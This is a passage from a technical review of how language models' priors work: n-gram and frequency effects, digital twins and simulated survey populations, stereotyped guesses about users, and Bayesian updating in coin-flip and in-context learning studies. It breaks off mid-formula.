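Nguyen chose each rule from a set of hundreds after seeing the model's prediction, so the 79% doesn't mean that the model applies an n-gram rule 79% of the time. Larger sets make matches easier to find, and he points out that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary would always agree with the model. To guard against this, he also compared the full probabilities. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance on TinyStories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the matches aren't just luck. But the fixed rule, which was chosen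 without seeing the model's answer, agreed with it far less often. Nguyen calls his result a description and not an explanation, because he can't say in advance which rule will fit.

Agreement can also have a simpler cause. After "Once upon a", any competent method will predict "time", whether it counts n-grams or not.

Nguyen trained the same model five times on the same text, in a different order each time. When the five models made similar predictions, some n-gram rule usually closely matched their predictions, even if the exact context was rare in the training text.

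Memorising passages can weaken these general statistics. Nguyen trained a model on TinyStories for ten passes, long enough for it to start overfitting. Even on the training text, its predictions eventually got worse when it could see only the last few tokens, though they kept improving when it could see the full context. He suggests that the model was using its capacity to memorise long passages at the expense of learning what usually follows a short phrase.

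### From single words to longer phrases

Models learn short patterns before long ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the probabilities that language models gave to words in new sentences with n-gram probabilities from the training text. They did this for 1,418 versions of models saved at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some weren't transformers.

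The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by pairs, triples and longer runs up to five words. Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the models' log probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its five-gram probability and how similar its meaning was to the words before it. This revealed three phases:

1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply from about zero.
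2. The weight on word frequency falls while the weight on five-grams rises.
3. The weights level off.

At the peak of the first phase, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in each model's predictions. The share fell later, most in the largest models, but after the earliest steps of training it never dropped below half. These are correlations, and the predictions of any model that predicts text well will correlate with n-gram counts to some extent, however the model works. The order of the phases is more informative, because it was nearly the same for every model, including those that weren't transformers. It also resembles the order in which small transformers learn to count tokens in a prompt.

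Even late in training, the models kept some of their early preference for common words, giving them more probability than the five-gram counts would suggest. Smaller models did so more than larger ones. This is consistent with Pythia 410M having a neuron that lowers the probability of common tokens.

### Which tasks follow training frequency

An n-gram covers only neighbouring words, but a question and its answer may be far apart in a training document. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore counted *task-grams*, which are pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer. The two phrases only have to occur in the same document. The estimated probability of the answer phrase is

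$$P(\text{answer phrase} \mid \text{question phrase}) = \frac{\text{documents that contain both}}{\text{occurrences of the question phrase}}$$

In an invented example, if "Pippi Longstocking" occurred 1,000 times and 400 documents contained both it and "Astrid Lindgren", the estimate would be 0.4. Wang and colleagues define *distributional memorisation* as the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the model gives to the same answer phrases. A high correlation means that the model tends to give higher probabilities to answers that were more often connected with the question in its training text.

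They tested Pythia models of various sizes on four tasks. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, at more than 0.35 in the larger models. It was weaker for the MMLU exam, where it was generally stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions. For translation and school mathematics problems, the correlations were not statistically significant. As model size increased, the correlation rose for trivia and fell for MMLU.

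The models translated better from languages with more relevant training text, but their word choices didn't follow the frequency of particular phrase pairs, so they seem to have learned a general skill from that text. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training text. The mathematics result is less convincing. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems, so the correlation may be missing only because they couldn't do the task.

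Because correlations can't show that the training text caused the predictions, Wang and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual documents. They compared the change to the weights that training on a document would cause with the change that would improve the answer to a test question. A document's estimated influence was greater when the two changes were more similar. Documents had the most influence on trivia answers, less on MMLU and the least on translation. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair had more influence than those with only the answer. But the researchers used only 50 documents per question and didn't retrain a model without them.

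In this report's terms, a high correlation on trivia questions points to stored facts more than to a population prior, because the number of times "Pippi Longstocking" and "Astrid Lindgren" appear together is specific to that question, while the frequency of "the" is the same for every question.

### When a likely answer displaces the right one

A prior is useful when the answer is uncertain, but some questions have only one correct answer, however unusual it is. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B three such tasks: counting a row of identical letters, decoding words in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet, and forming an acronym from a list of words.

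The model did much better when the right answer was common. In the counting task, it did well when the number was a multiple of ten and got most other numbers wrong every time. When decoding "jogjefm", it correctly wrote the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l one by one, but then gave the word as "infield" instead of "infidel". Models show a similar preference when they simulate a coin flip and choose heads too often, although a coin flip has no correct answer.

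Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and the other was fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. None of the test answers appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Task | Original model | With the extra instruction | All layers fine-tuned | Best single layer fine-tuned |
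|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| Decoding | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

They conclude that the model already represented the information it needed, and that the prior led it away from the right answer. The extra instruction is good evidence for this in counting and acronyms, because it helped without explaining how to do the task. It barely helped in decoding, but the "infidel" example supports the conclusion more directly, since the model had already written the correct letters.

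The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret, because thousands of examples could teach the model a better method as well as weaken its prior. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters, two tasks in which every answer is about equally rare. Accuracy improved much less on these. That supports their view, though multiplication may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples. After fine-tuning, the model's wrong counts no longer tended to be multiples of ten, and its errors became more frequent as the rows got longer, as one would expect if it were actually counting.

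Probes did not find the correct answers in the hidden states. They seemed to work when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but their accuracy fell to zero on new answers, so they had evidently learned the particular answers. The hidden states contained enough information for a lightly retrained model to work out the answer, but apparently not the finished answer in a form that a simple probe could read.

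Zhang and colleagues also looked for the prior inside the model. They first had the model predict the decoded word before giving it the code, which produced a ranking of words based on the prior alone. They then used the logit lens to find which layers ranked words similarly when the code was present. Most layers produced a similar ranking either on nearly every question or on almost none.

Removing the prior directly proved difficult. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model from writing to the direction that represents token frequency, its accuracy was 19.8% on counting, somewhat above the original, but only 6.7% on acronyms. This suggests the prior in these tasks involves more than the frequency of single tokens. To choose "infield" over "infidel", a model needs some expectation of which letters and word pieces go together.

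## Base rates about people and groups

A model can guess a person's opinions much as it guesses a birthplace from the sound of a name. Suppose a prompt describes a woman and asks how strongly she would agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, that most people can be trusted. The model could use what the prompt says about her, how people of her age and education tend to answer, or how people in general answer. If most people answer 4 or 5, a model that ignores the description and always answers 4 will rarely be far off.

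### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as one particular person, usually because the prompt contains a lot of information about them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They started from a survey in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

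The accuracy on each outcome depends on how far the twins' answers are from the people's:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between a person's answer and the twin's}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation across people, which is high when people who gave higher answers than others have twins who also did. The table shows the averages over all outcomes.

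| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model beat random answers by 0.119 when given the full profile and by 0.105 when given no personal data, so 88% of the gain over chance needed no information about the person. With only demographics added, it reached 98% of the gain, and the small remaining difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.37).

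Some of that 88% may not require knowledge of people. Random guesses often fall near the ends of the scale, where they can be very wrong. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, random guesses would have an accuracy of 0.667, and always answering 0.5 would raise it to 0.75. A model could therefore beat chance just by avoiding extreme answers.

### Closeness and order

Personal information made much more difference to the correlation, which rose from 0.080 with no personal data to 0.197 with the full profile. On one outcome, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full profile, while accuracy hardly changed.

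This is possible because accuracy measures how close the answers are, and correlation measures whether the model gets the differences between people right. Suppose three people answer 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Model's answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.89 | Undefined (Peng and colleagues count it as 0) |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1 |

A company that wants to estimate each customer's rating would do better with the first model. It would need the second to find the customers who would give the highest ratings, because the first can't distinguish between customers.

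The correlation also depends on what it is calculated across. An earlier study of twins, based on two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it was calculated across questions for each person. Almost everyone agrees with some statements more than with others, so a model can do well on that measure by predicting the same typical answers for everyone.

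A correlation of 0.197 is low, but the profiles may not contain enough information for a much higher one. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model, on the same profiles and some participants' answers to the new questions. It needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins, which were given none. Even with answers from 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29. When the only information it had about participants was their demographics, XGBoost never matched the twins.

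The model with no personal data had a correlation of 0.080, even though it got the same description for every person. One likely reason is that about half of the outcomes used different versions of a question for different participants, and each twin saw the same version as its human counterpart.

Twins can do much better when the new questions resemble the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions left out of the profiles. Accuracy and correlation both rose as they added more of each person's answers. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, each from a different open model. The test questions came from the same survey as the profiles, so a profile probably often contained answers to related questions, whereas the Columbia group deliberately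 asked about new topics.

### Which personal details help

The value of personal details also depends on the topic. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on votes from Debate.org, a former online debating site. The models predicted whether a user agreed with a statement. The study scored them with macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree", so a model that always gives the more common answer scores low.

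| Information about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Here the models did no better than chance without personal information. This is partly because the scoring doesn't reward typical answers the way the Columbia accuracy measure does. Another reason is that people on a debating site tend to discuss divisive questions, which have no typical answer.

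Demographics helped most with politics and religion, where replacing them with earlier opinions brought little or no improvement. Demographics barely helped with sports and entertainment, but earlier opinions did. Malone and colleagues suggest that a person's social group is a better guide to their politics than to their taste in sport.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that personal details did almost nothing to improve models' predictions of individual people's responses. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability a model gave to each participant's actual responses. They then put a short interview before each transcript, with whatever they knew of the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results.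 The effect ranged from slightly harmful (d = −0.02) to slightly helpful (d = 0.02), where d is a difference in standard deviations and 0.2 is usually considered small.

This held even in experiments on child development and ageing, where a participant's age is known to matter. The models may have failed to use the information, or it may have added little because the transcript also contains the participant's earlier choices. By the middle of an experiment, those choices may predict the next one better than age or nationality could. Testing the models on each participant's first few responses would help separate the two explanations.

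### How well the priors match real populations

If a model answers for a group, its answer can only be as good as its estimate of the group. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models' estimates with ten large datasets on the US population, covering topics including health, income, education and crime. A typical question is "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" They got each model's estimate in two ways, by reading off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" and by asking it directly for a percentage.

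The score compares the model's distance *D* from the true distribution with that of a baseline that knows nothing about the population:

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D(\text{model}, \text{truth})}{D(\text{baseline}, \text{truth})},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose 25% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana and the model estimates 40% (both figures are invented). The model is off by 0.15 each for "yes" and "no", so its distance is 0.30. A baseline that gives each answer 50% has a distance of 0.50. The model's distance is 40% smaller, so it scores 40.

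When Plečko and colleagues read off the probabilities of the answers, the best models averaged 22 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on questions that combined several. When they asked the models for percentages instead, the best averages were 41 and 33. The second method seems fairer, because a model that correctly estimates that 25% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana might still answer "no" with great confidence when asked about a particular 16-year-old.

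On questions that combined several characteristics, a baseline that gave every subgroup the overall population rate scored 46, higher than any of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The baseline has an advantage because it is given the true overall rate, which a model has to recall or estimate. Still, a model with accurate information about how the rate varies between subgroups should have beaten it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

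The Columbia twins' averages also differed from the human averages, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues think it plausible that the model's training text represents such people better, in which case its default answers would also fit them better.

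Post-training can also move a model's predictions away from what people do. Binz and colleagues found that models predicted participants' responses less well after post-training than before. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept improving from one generation to the next.

### Who is the pilot?

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models, about a man and a woman who work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Both models gave a higher probability that the man was the pilot than people had given in a 2019 study. In a similar question about a doctor and a nurse, people put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 70% on average, GPT-4o at about 73% and Claude at about 65%.

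A higher estimate than people's isn't necessarily an exaggerated stereotype, because people's estimates may be too low. The right answer depends on the share of men in both jobs. Suppose 60% of doctors are men and 90% of nurses are women (invented figures). For a randomly chosen doctor and nurse of different sexes, the probability that the man is the doctor is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.93$$

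Judged by these figures, both the models and the human participants would have underestimated the chance. Vitali and Banaji compared the models with people rather than with employment statistics, so their results don't show whether the models' priors are accurate. The models' estimates also changed with the order of the questions.

The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to another result. The models harshly criticised a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. Vitali and Banaji consider this inconsistent, because the models had used similar base rates themselves. But in a separate experiment, the models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that were true, the man and the woman would both have to be doctors, and the criticism of the person's accuracy would be justified.

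### Too little variety

Kinzinger and Hartmann note that the Columbia twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some loss of variety is normal when a model predicts individuals. If 60% of a group prefer tea to coffee and nothing distinguishes the members, the best guess for each is tea, so a population made up of these guesses would contain nobody who prefers coffee.

The same applies to answers on a scale. If the best available predictions have a correlation *r* with people's answers, the ones with the smallest squared error satisfy

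$$\text{SD}_{\text{predictions}} = r \times \text{SD}_{\text{people}}$$

If a model's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers, they should vary only a fifth as much as the real ones. Low variety is therefore acceptable in itself for predicting individuals, but it is a fault when researchers use the model's answers to simulate a population.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them take a personality test with five answer options per question. To measure variety, they calculated how many options the personas effectively used. With *p* for the share of personas choosing each option, this is

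$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

E is 1 if everyone picks the same option and 5 if all five options are equally popular. People averaged 3.69, and seven of the eight models scored lower. The lowest, CoSER-Llama-8B, averaged 1.36 and chose the middle option 83.7% of the time. Adding personas did little to make the simulated populations cover the range of human answers.

Differences between groups can also be too large. In the models that followed their personas most closely, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, whereas a difference of two would be huge among real people. The design partly explains this, because the prompt stated each persona's trait level, and real people have no such labels.

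*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared two ways to simulate a population, using profiles of real Turkish survey respondents. In the first, a model answered separately for each of 40 people, and in the second, it estimated the whole distribution of answers at once. The most popular option got an average of 69% of the choices with the first method and 36% with the second. On real survey questions, the second method's results were 7 to 10 points closer to the true ones on a 100-point scale, but it overcorrected, producing 1.26 to 1.37 times the variation found among people, where the first had produced about half.

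Özkan also tried to reproduce the result of a past Turkish election. When the model answered person by person, the largest party got 88.0% of the vote, compared with 42.6% in the election. When the model estimated the whole distribution, it came much closer, but it may simply have memorised the result.

### Prior knowledge as an amount of data

An error rate alone doesn't show how much a model knows about a population, because some outcomes are easy to guess. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure called the *equivalent sample size*. It is the number of people whose data a conventional algorithm would need in order to predict as well as the language model:

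$$N^* = \min\{N : e_N \le e_{\text{LLM}}\}$$

Here *e*_LLM is the language model's error, and *e*_N is the average error of the algorithm after training on *N* people. The XGBoost comparison in the Columbia study used the same idea, but with correlation instead of error.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a US household survey. The prompt described a person's age, sex, job, education, health and family, and the model had to predict one further fact. The survey data came out after the model's training cutoff, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The table gives lower bounds at 95% confidence, so the true equivalent sample sizes could be larger.

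| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Minimum N*, against penalised regression | Minimum N*, against a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking alcohol | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | about $12.50 | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on home ownership and smoking, but its knowledge was worth hundreds of people's data for home ownership and possibly none for smoking. This is probably because the base rates differ. An algorithm that has seen only one person can do no better than predict that person's answer for everyone. If 12% of people smoke (an invented figure), it will be wrong 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21% of the time on average, slightly less often than GPT-4. If 60% own a home, it will be wrong 48% of the time, twice as often as GPT-4 (24%).

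The measure depends on the algorithm used for comparison, as the two columns show. It also doesn't separate knowledge of the overall rate from knowledge of how the outcome varies with age, income and so on. Either kind of knowledge could give a model a sizeable N* on some outcomes.

### Inference from the text and guesses about the group

A user who writes "I turn 17 next month, the week before my driving test" has revealed her age. If she only asks how to book a driving test, a model may reasonably predict that she is probably young, but that prediction is based on the group of people who ask about driving tests.

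*DAIQ*, a 2025 audit, reports that models guess users' demographics from questions that don't reveal them. It attributes the guessing to the models' priors, because the rate stayed about the same across repeated runs. That rules out random variation, but a question's topic can still be some real evidence of who is asking.

A model can also make such guesses without stating them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes to look for assumptions about a user in the hidden states of open models. When a conversation included content stereotypically associated with a group, the probes became more likely to detect that group. But when the researchers asked the models directly about the user, the models named the group in no more than 2% of answers.

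Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, tested what happens when the evidence fits a stereotype and when it doesn't. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, typically a job and one or two hobbies. A third of the users fitted a common stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another third went against one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and the rest did neither. The models then did six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift and describing the user's apartment.

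Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four categories. The examples here are invented, for the nurse who does yoga:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Grounded: restates a fact | She does yoga |
| Reasonable: follows in one common-sense step | She works with patients |
| Stereotype: relies on what people associate with the group | She is gentle and motherly |
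| Fabricated: has no basis | She has two brothers |

A stereotyped claim counts as unsupported even if it is true of the user, which makes the categories suitable for studying where claims come from. A human annotator who couldn't see the model's labels chose the same label for 89.8% of 400 sampled claims.

On average, 10.5% of the claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were fabricated. The share of unsupported claims was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for those who went against one, and it was higher for the first group in all 12 models. The models apparently added more of their own assumptions when the facts fitted a familiar type. But Sun and colleagues calculated this gap for stereotypes and fabrications together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from guesses about groups. The share of unsupported claims also varied by task. It was 27% for the gift and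 59% for the apartment, about which the three facts gave almost no information.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) ran a smaller but more direct test, in which following a stereotype leads to the wrong answer. Three students had written short answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy wrote the most formal answer. A 28-year-old woman wrote about having a home and a car, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match each answer to its writer.

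Claude Fable 5 matched the boy's text correctly in 33 of 36 attempts. DeepSeek V4 matched it correctly in only 4 of 42 and usually attributed it to the woman. Its stated confidence averaged 88% across all three texts. The weaker models' explanations mentioned qualities such as emotional maturity, so these models seem to have treated formal writing as a sign of age.

A correct match doesn't prove that a model found evidence of the boy's age in his text, since it could have matched the other two first and then matched him by elimination. When Lee removed the list of writers and asked for an age, Claude Fable 5 was right only 26% of the time, and three models were never right in 42 attempts each. The boy's answer may not contain enough evidence of his age, in which case any specific estimate would have to rely on a prior. With only three texts, the experiment also can't show how often models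 make this mistake with other writers.

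## How priors and evidence combine

A model's prior should matter less when the prompt contains more evidence. Bayes' rule, a result from probability theory, specifies exactly how to weigh the two.

### Bayes' rule and a coin

Let θ be the unknown probability that a coin lands on heads, and *D* the flips seen so far. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta|D) = \frac{p(D|\theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prior, p(θ), is how plausible each value of θ is before any flips. The likelihood, p(D|θ), is how probable the observed flips would be if θ had that value. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, p(θ|D).

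A convenient prior for coins is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) works as if one had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After *k* heads in *n* real flips, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the probability of heads on the next flip is its mean:

$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

Suppose someone expects the coin to favour heads and starts with Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.7. They then see 2 heads in 10 flips. Their posterior mean is (7 + 2)/(10 + 10), or 0.45. Someone who considers every value of θ equally plausible starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and the same flips give them a posterior mean of 3/12, or 0.25. The table shows what happens if 20% of the flips continue to be heads.

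| Flips seen | Posterior mean, starting from Beta(7, 3) | Posterior mean, starting from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.206 |
| 1,000 | 0.205 | 0.201 |

The bad prior fades because it only ever counts for ten imaginary flips, while the number of real flips keeps growing.

A model's prediction can be wrong because its prior is bad or because it misuses the evidence. Researchers can use coin flips to distinguish the two, since they can calculate the right answer at every step.

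### Coin flips in a prompt

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Some of the models use two tokens for "tails" but one for "heads", which suggests that "tails" was rarer in their training text.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt: "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." Base models, which have had no post-training, still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Post-trained models did slightly better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%. In the Pythia family, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

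Listing earlier flips in the prompt had more effect than stating the probability. As few as three flips made Llama 3.1 8B's predictions clearly more accurate, although even 100 didn't bring them all the way to the right probability. A Bayesian who trusted the speaker would learn more from one sentence stating the probability than from dozens of flips, but the base models made almost no use of such a sentence.

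To see how models weigh old evidence against new, Gupta and colleagues used a coin that changed. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from one that does so 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating adapted too slowly to match the models' predictions, so the researchers added a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1:

$$a \leftarrow \gamma a + [\text{heads}], \qquad b \leftarrow \gamma b + [\text{tails}]$$

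The brackets stand for 1 if the latest flip had that result and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary rule. With a lower γ, the prior and all earlier flips lose weight each time a new flip arrives. The total weight of all the flips cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which the table gives in brackets as a rough measure of how many flips the model uses.

| Model | γ for the base model | γ after post-training |
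|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Gupta and colleagues' own figures make it hard to accept their claims that the discount is slight and that most errors come from bad priors rather than bad updates. A model that takes only two flips into account can't learn how often a coin lands on heads, however many flips it sees. Some discounting is sensible if a coin may change, as this one did, but a discount this steep would be a mistake for almost any coin. Gupta and colleagues also report that post-training generally lowers γ, but γ rose for one of the three models in the table.

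In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven post-trained models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin whose bias stayed fixed. The flips arrived one at a time in a conversation, and after each one the model had to predict the next. All the models' predictions tended to move in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

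A bad prior can't explain the larger models' errors late in the sequence, because after 25 heads in 100 flips the uniform prior gives a probability of heads of 0.25, and even Beta(7, 3) gives only 0.29. The prompt, "Predict the next flip", may explain some of these errors. The best single guess for a coin that lands on heads 25% of the time is always tails, so a model that answers with its best guess could estimate the coin's bias correctly and still put nearly all its probability on "tails".

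The format of the evidence also mattered. When Samanta and colleagues put all the flips into one prompt instead of a conversation, the smaller models sometimes gave visibly different predictions, although Bayes' rule would give the same answer in both cases.

In another test, the models had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predict the viewer's rating of a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions didn't reliably improve. The Bayesian calculation used more detailed information about each type than the models had, so some gap between its predictions and theirs was to be expected.

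### Adding up prior and evidence

Many prompts contain examples that go against a model's usual behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how many examples it takes to change that behaviour. They start from Bayes' rule for two possibilities: *c*, the behaviour in the examples, and *c′*, the usual behaviour. If *x* is the prompt, then

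$$\text{log odds with } x = \text{log odds without } x + \log \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ under } c}{\text{probability of } x \text{ under } c'}$$

The odds are the probability of *c* divided by that of *c′*. On the right, the first term is the prior and the second is the evidence. If the examples were independent evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to their number, *N*. Earlier studies found that it grows more slowly in language models, so Bigelow and colleagues raise *N* to a power below 1.

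They also add a term for *steering*, which means changing the hidden states directly. To steer a model, researchers average its hidden states over inputs that show the new behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that show the usual one. They then add the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength *m*, to the hidden states while the model runs. The full formula is

$$\text{log odds} = b + kN^{1-\alpha} + am$$

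where *b* is the prior and *k*, α and *a* are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Suppose that b = −6, k = 1 and α = 0.5, and that steering adds 2 (all invented figures). The probability of the new behaviour is then:

| Examples | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 99.8% |

The first few examples barely change the probability, although each adds to the log odds. The behaviour then switches fairly quickly around the point where the log odds reach zero. A modest amount of steering moves that point from 36 examples to 16.

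One of their tests asked a model to label sentences from financial news as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". The examples consistently swapped the labels, like the hate-speech examples described earlier. The labels' usual meanings act as the prior, and each swapped example is evidence against them. Llama 3.1 8B needed many examples before it followed the new labels, and steering made it switch after fewer or more examples, depending on the direction of steering. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's actual probabilities on data not used for fitting.

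In the five main tasks, the examples showed someone answering questions as a narcissist would, for instance, or as a person who believes life has no meaning. The correlation in those tasks averaged 0.98 on steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. The formula can therefore estimate results at untested steering strengths for a task that researchers have already measured, but they would need new measurements to set its constants for another task.

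The formula describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, and individual prompts can deviate from them. It also fails when the steering is very strong, because the model's answers then drift towards chance regardless of how many examples the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior, but the formula's good fit doesn't show that the model has a separate prior for steering to change, because any fixed contribution to the log odds would enter the formula in the same way.

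### Two kinds of prior over tasks

A model's priors in a coin experiment come from training, and so does its method for using examples. Researchers study how both develop by training small transformers on artificial tasks, where they control exactly what each model has seen.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds of task. In the simplest, the model is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn, with each ball put back after the draw, and predicts the colour of the next one. The training sequences come from a fixed set of *D* urns, each with its own mix of colours. There are two good ways to predict the next ball.

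The *memorising predictor* has a prior that covers only the urns seen in training. It uses the draws in the prompt to work out which of those urns they probably came from, and averages the urns' colour mixes accordingly:

$$M(\text{next}|\text{prompt}) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p(\text{urn}_i|\text{prompt})\; p(\text{next}|\text{urn}_i)$$

The *generalising predictor* has a prior that covers every possible mix of colours, so an integral over all mixes *w* replaces the sum:

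$$G(\text{next}|\text{prompt}) = \int p(w|\text{prompt})\; p(\text{next}|w)\; dw$$

With two colours and a uniform prior, this is the same as the coin formula, which adds one to each count and then takes the proportion.

Suppose the training set had only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%. The table compares the two predictors on one of these urns and on a new one.

| Draws in the prompt | True share of red | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
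|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red in 3, from the 20% urn | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 red in 10, from a new urn | 50% | 24% | 50% |

The memorising predictor needs fewer draws when the urn is familiar, but it's badly wrong about the new one, because its prior gives a half-red urn a probability of zero. Unlike the bad prior in the coin example, a prior of zero stays at zero however many draws there are.

"Memorising" here means storing the urns' colour mixes, not whole sequences. These mixes are memorised regularities, and the model still needs the prompt to choose between them.

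### What decides between them

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports that when a model can solve a task either from its context (in-context learning) or from what its weights have stored (in-weights learning), it first uses the context and then gradually switches to the weights during training. As a result, the model can get worse at new tasks as training continues, even while it gets better at the tasks it is training on.

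Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by applying Bayes' rule a second time, to training itself. They describe the trained model's prediction as a weighted average of the two predictors:

$$\text{prediction} = \sigma(\eta)\, M + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\, G$$

The function σ turns the log odds η into a weight between 0 and 1. After *T* steps of training on *D* tasks,

$$\eta = cT^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)$$

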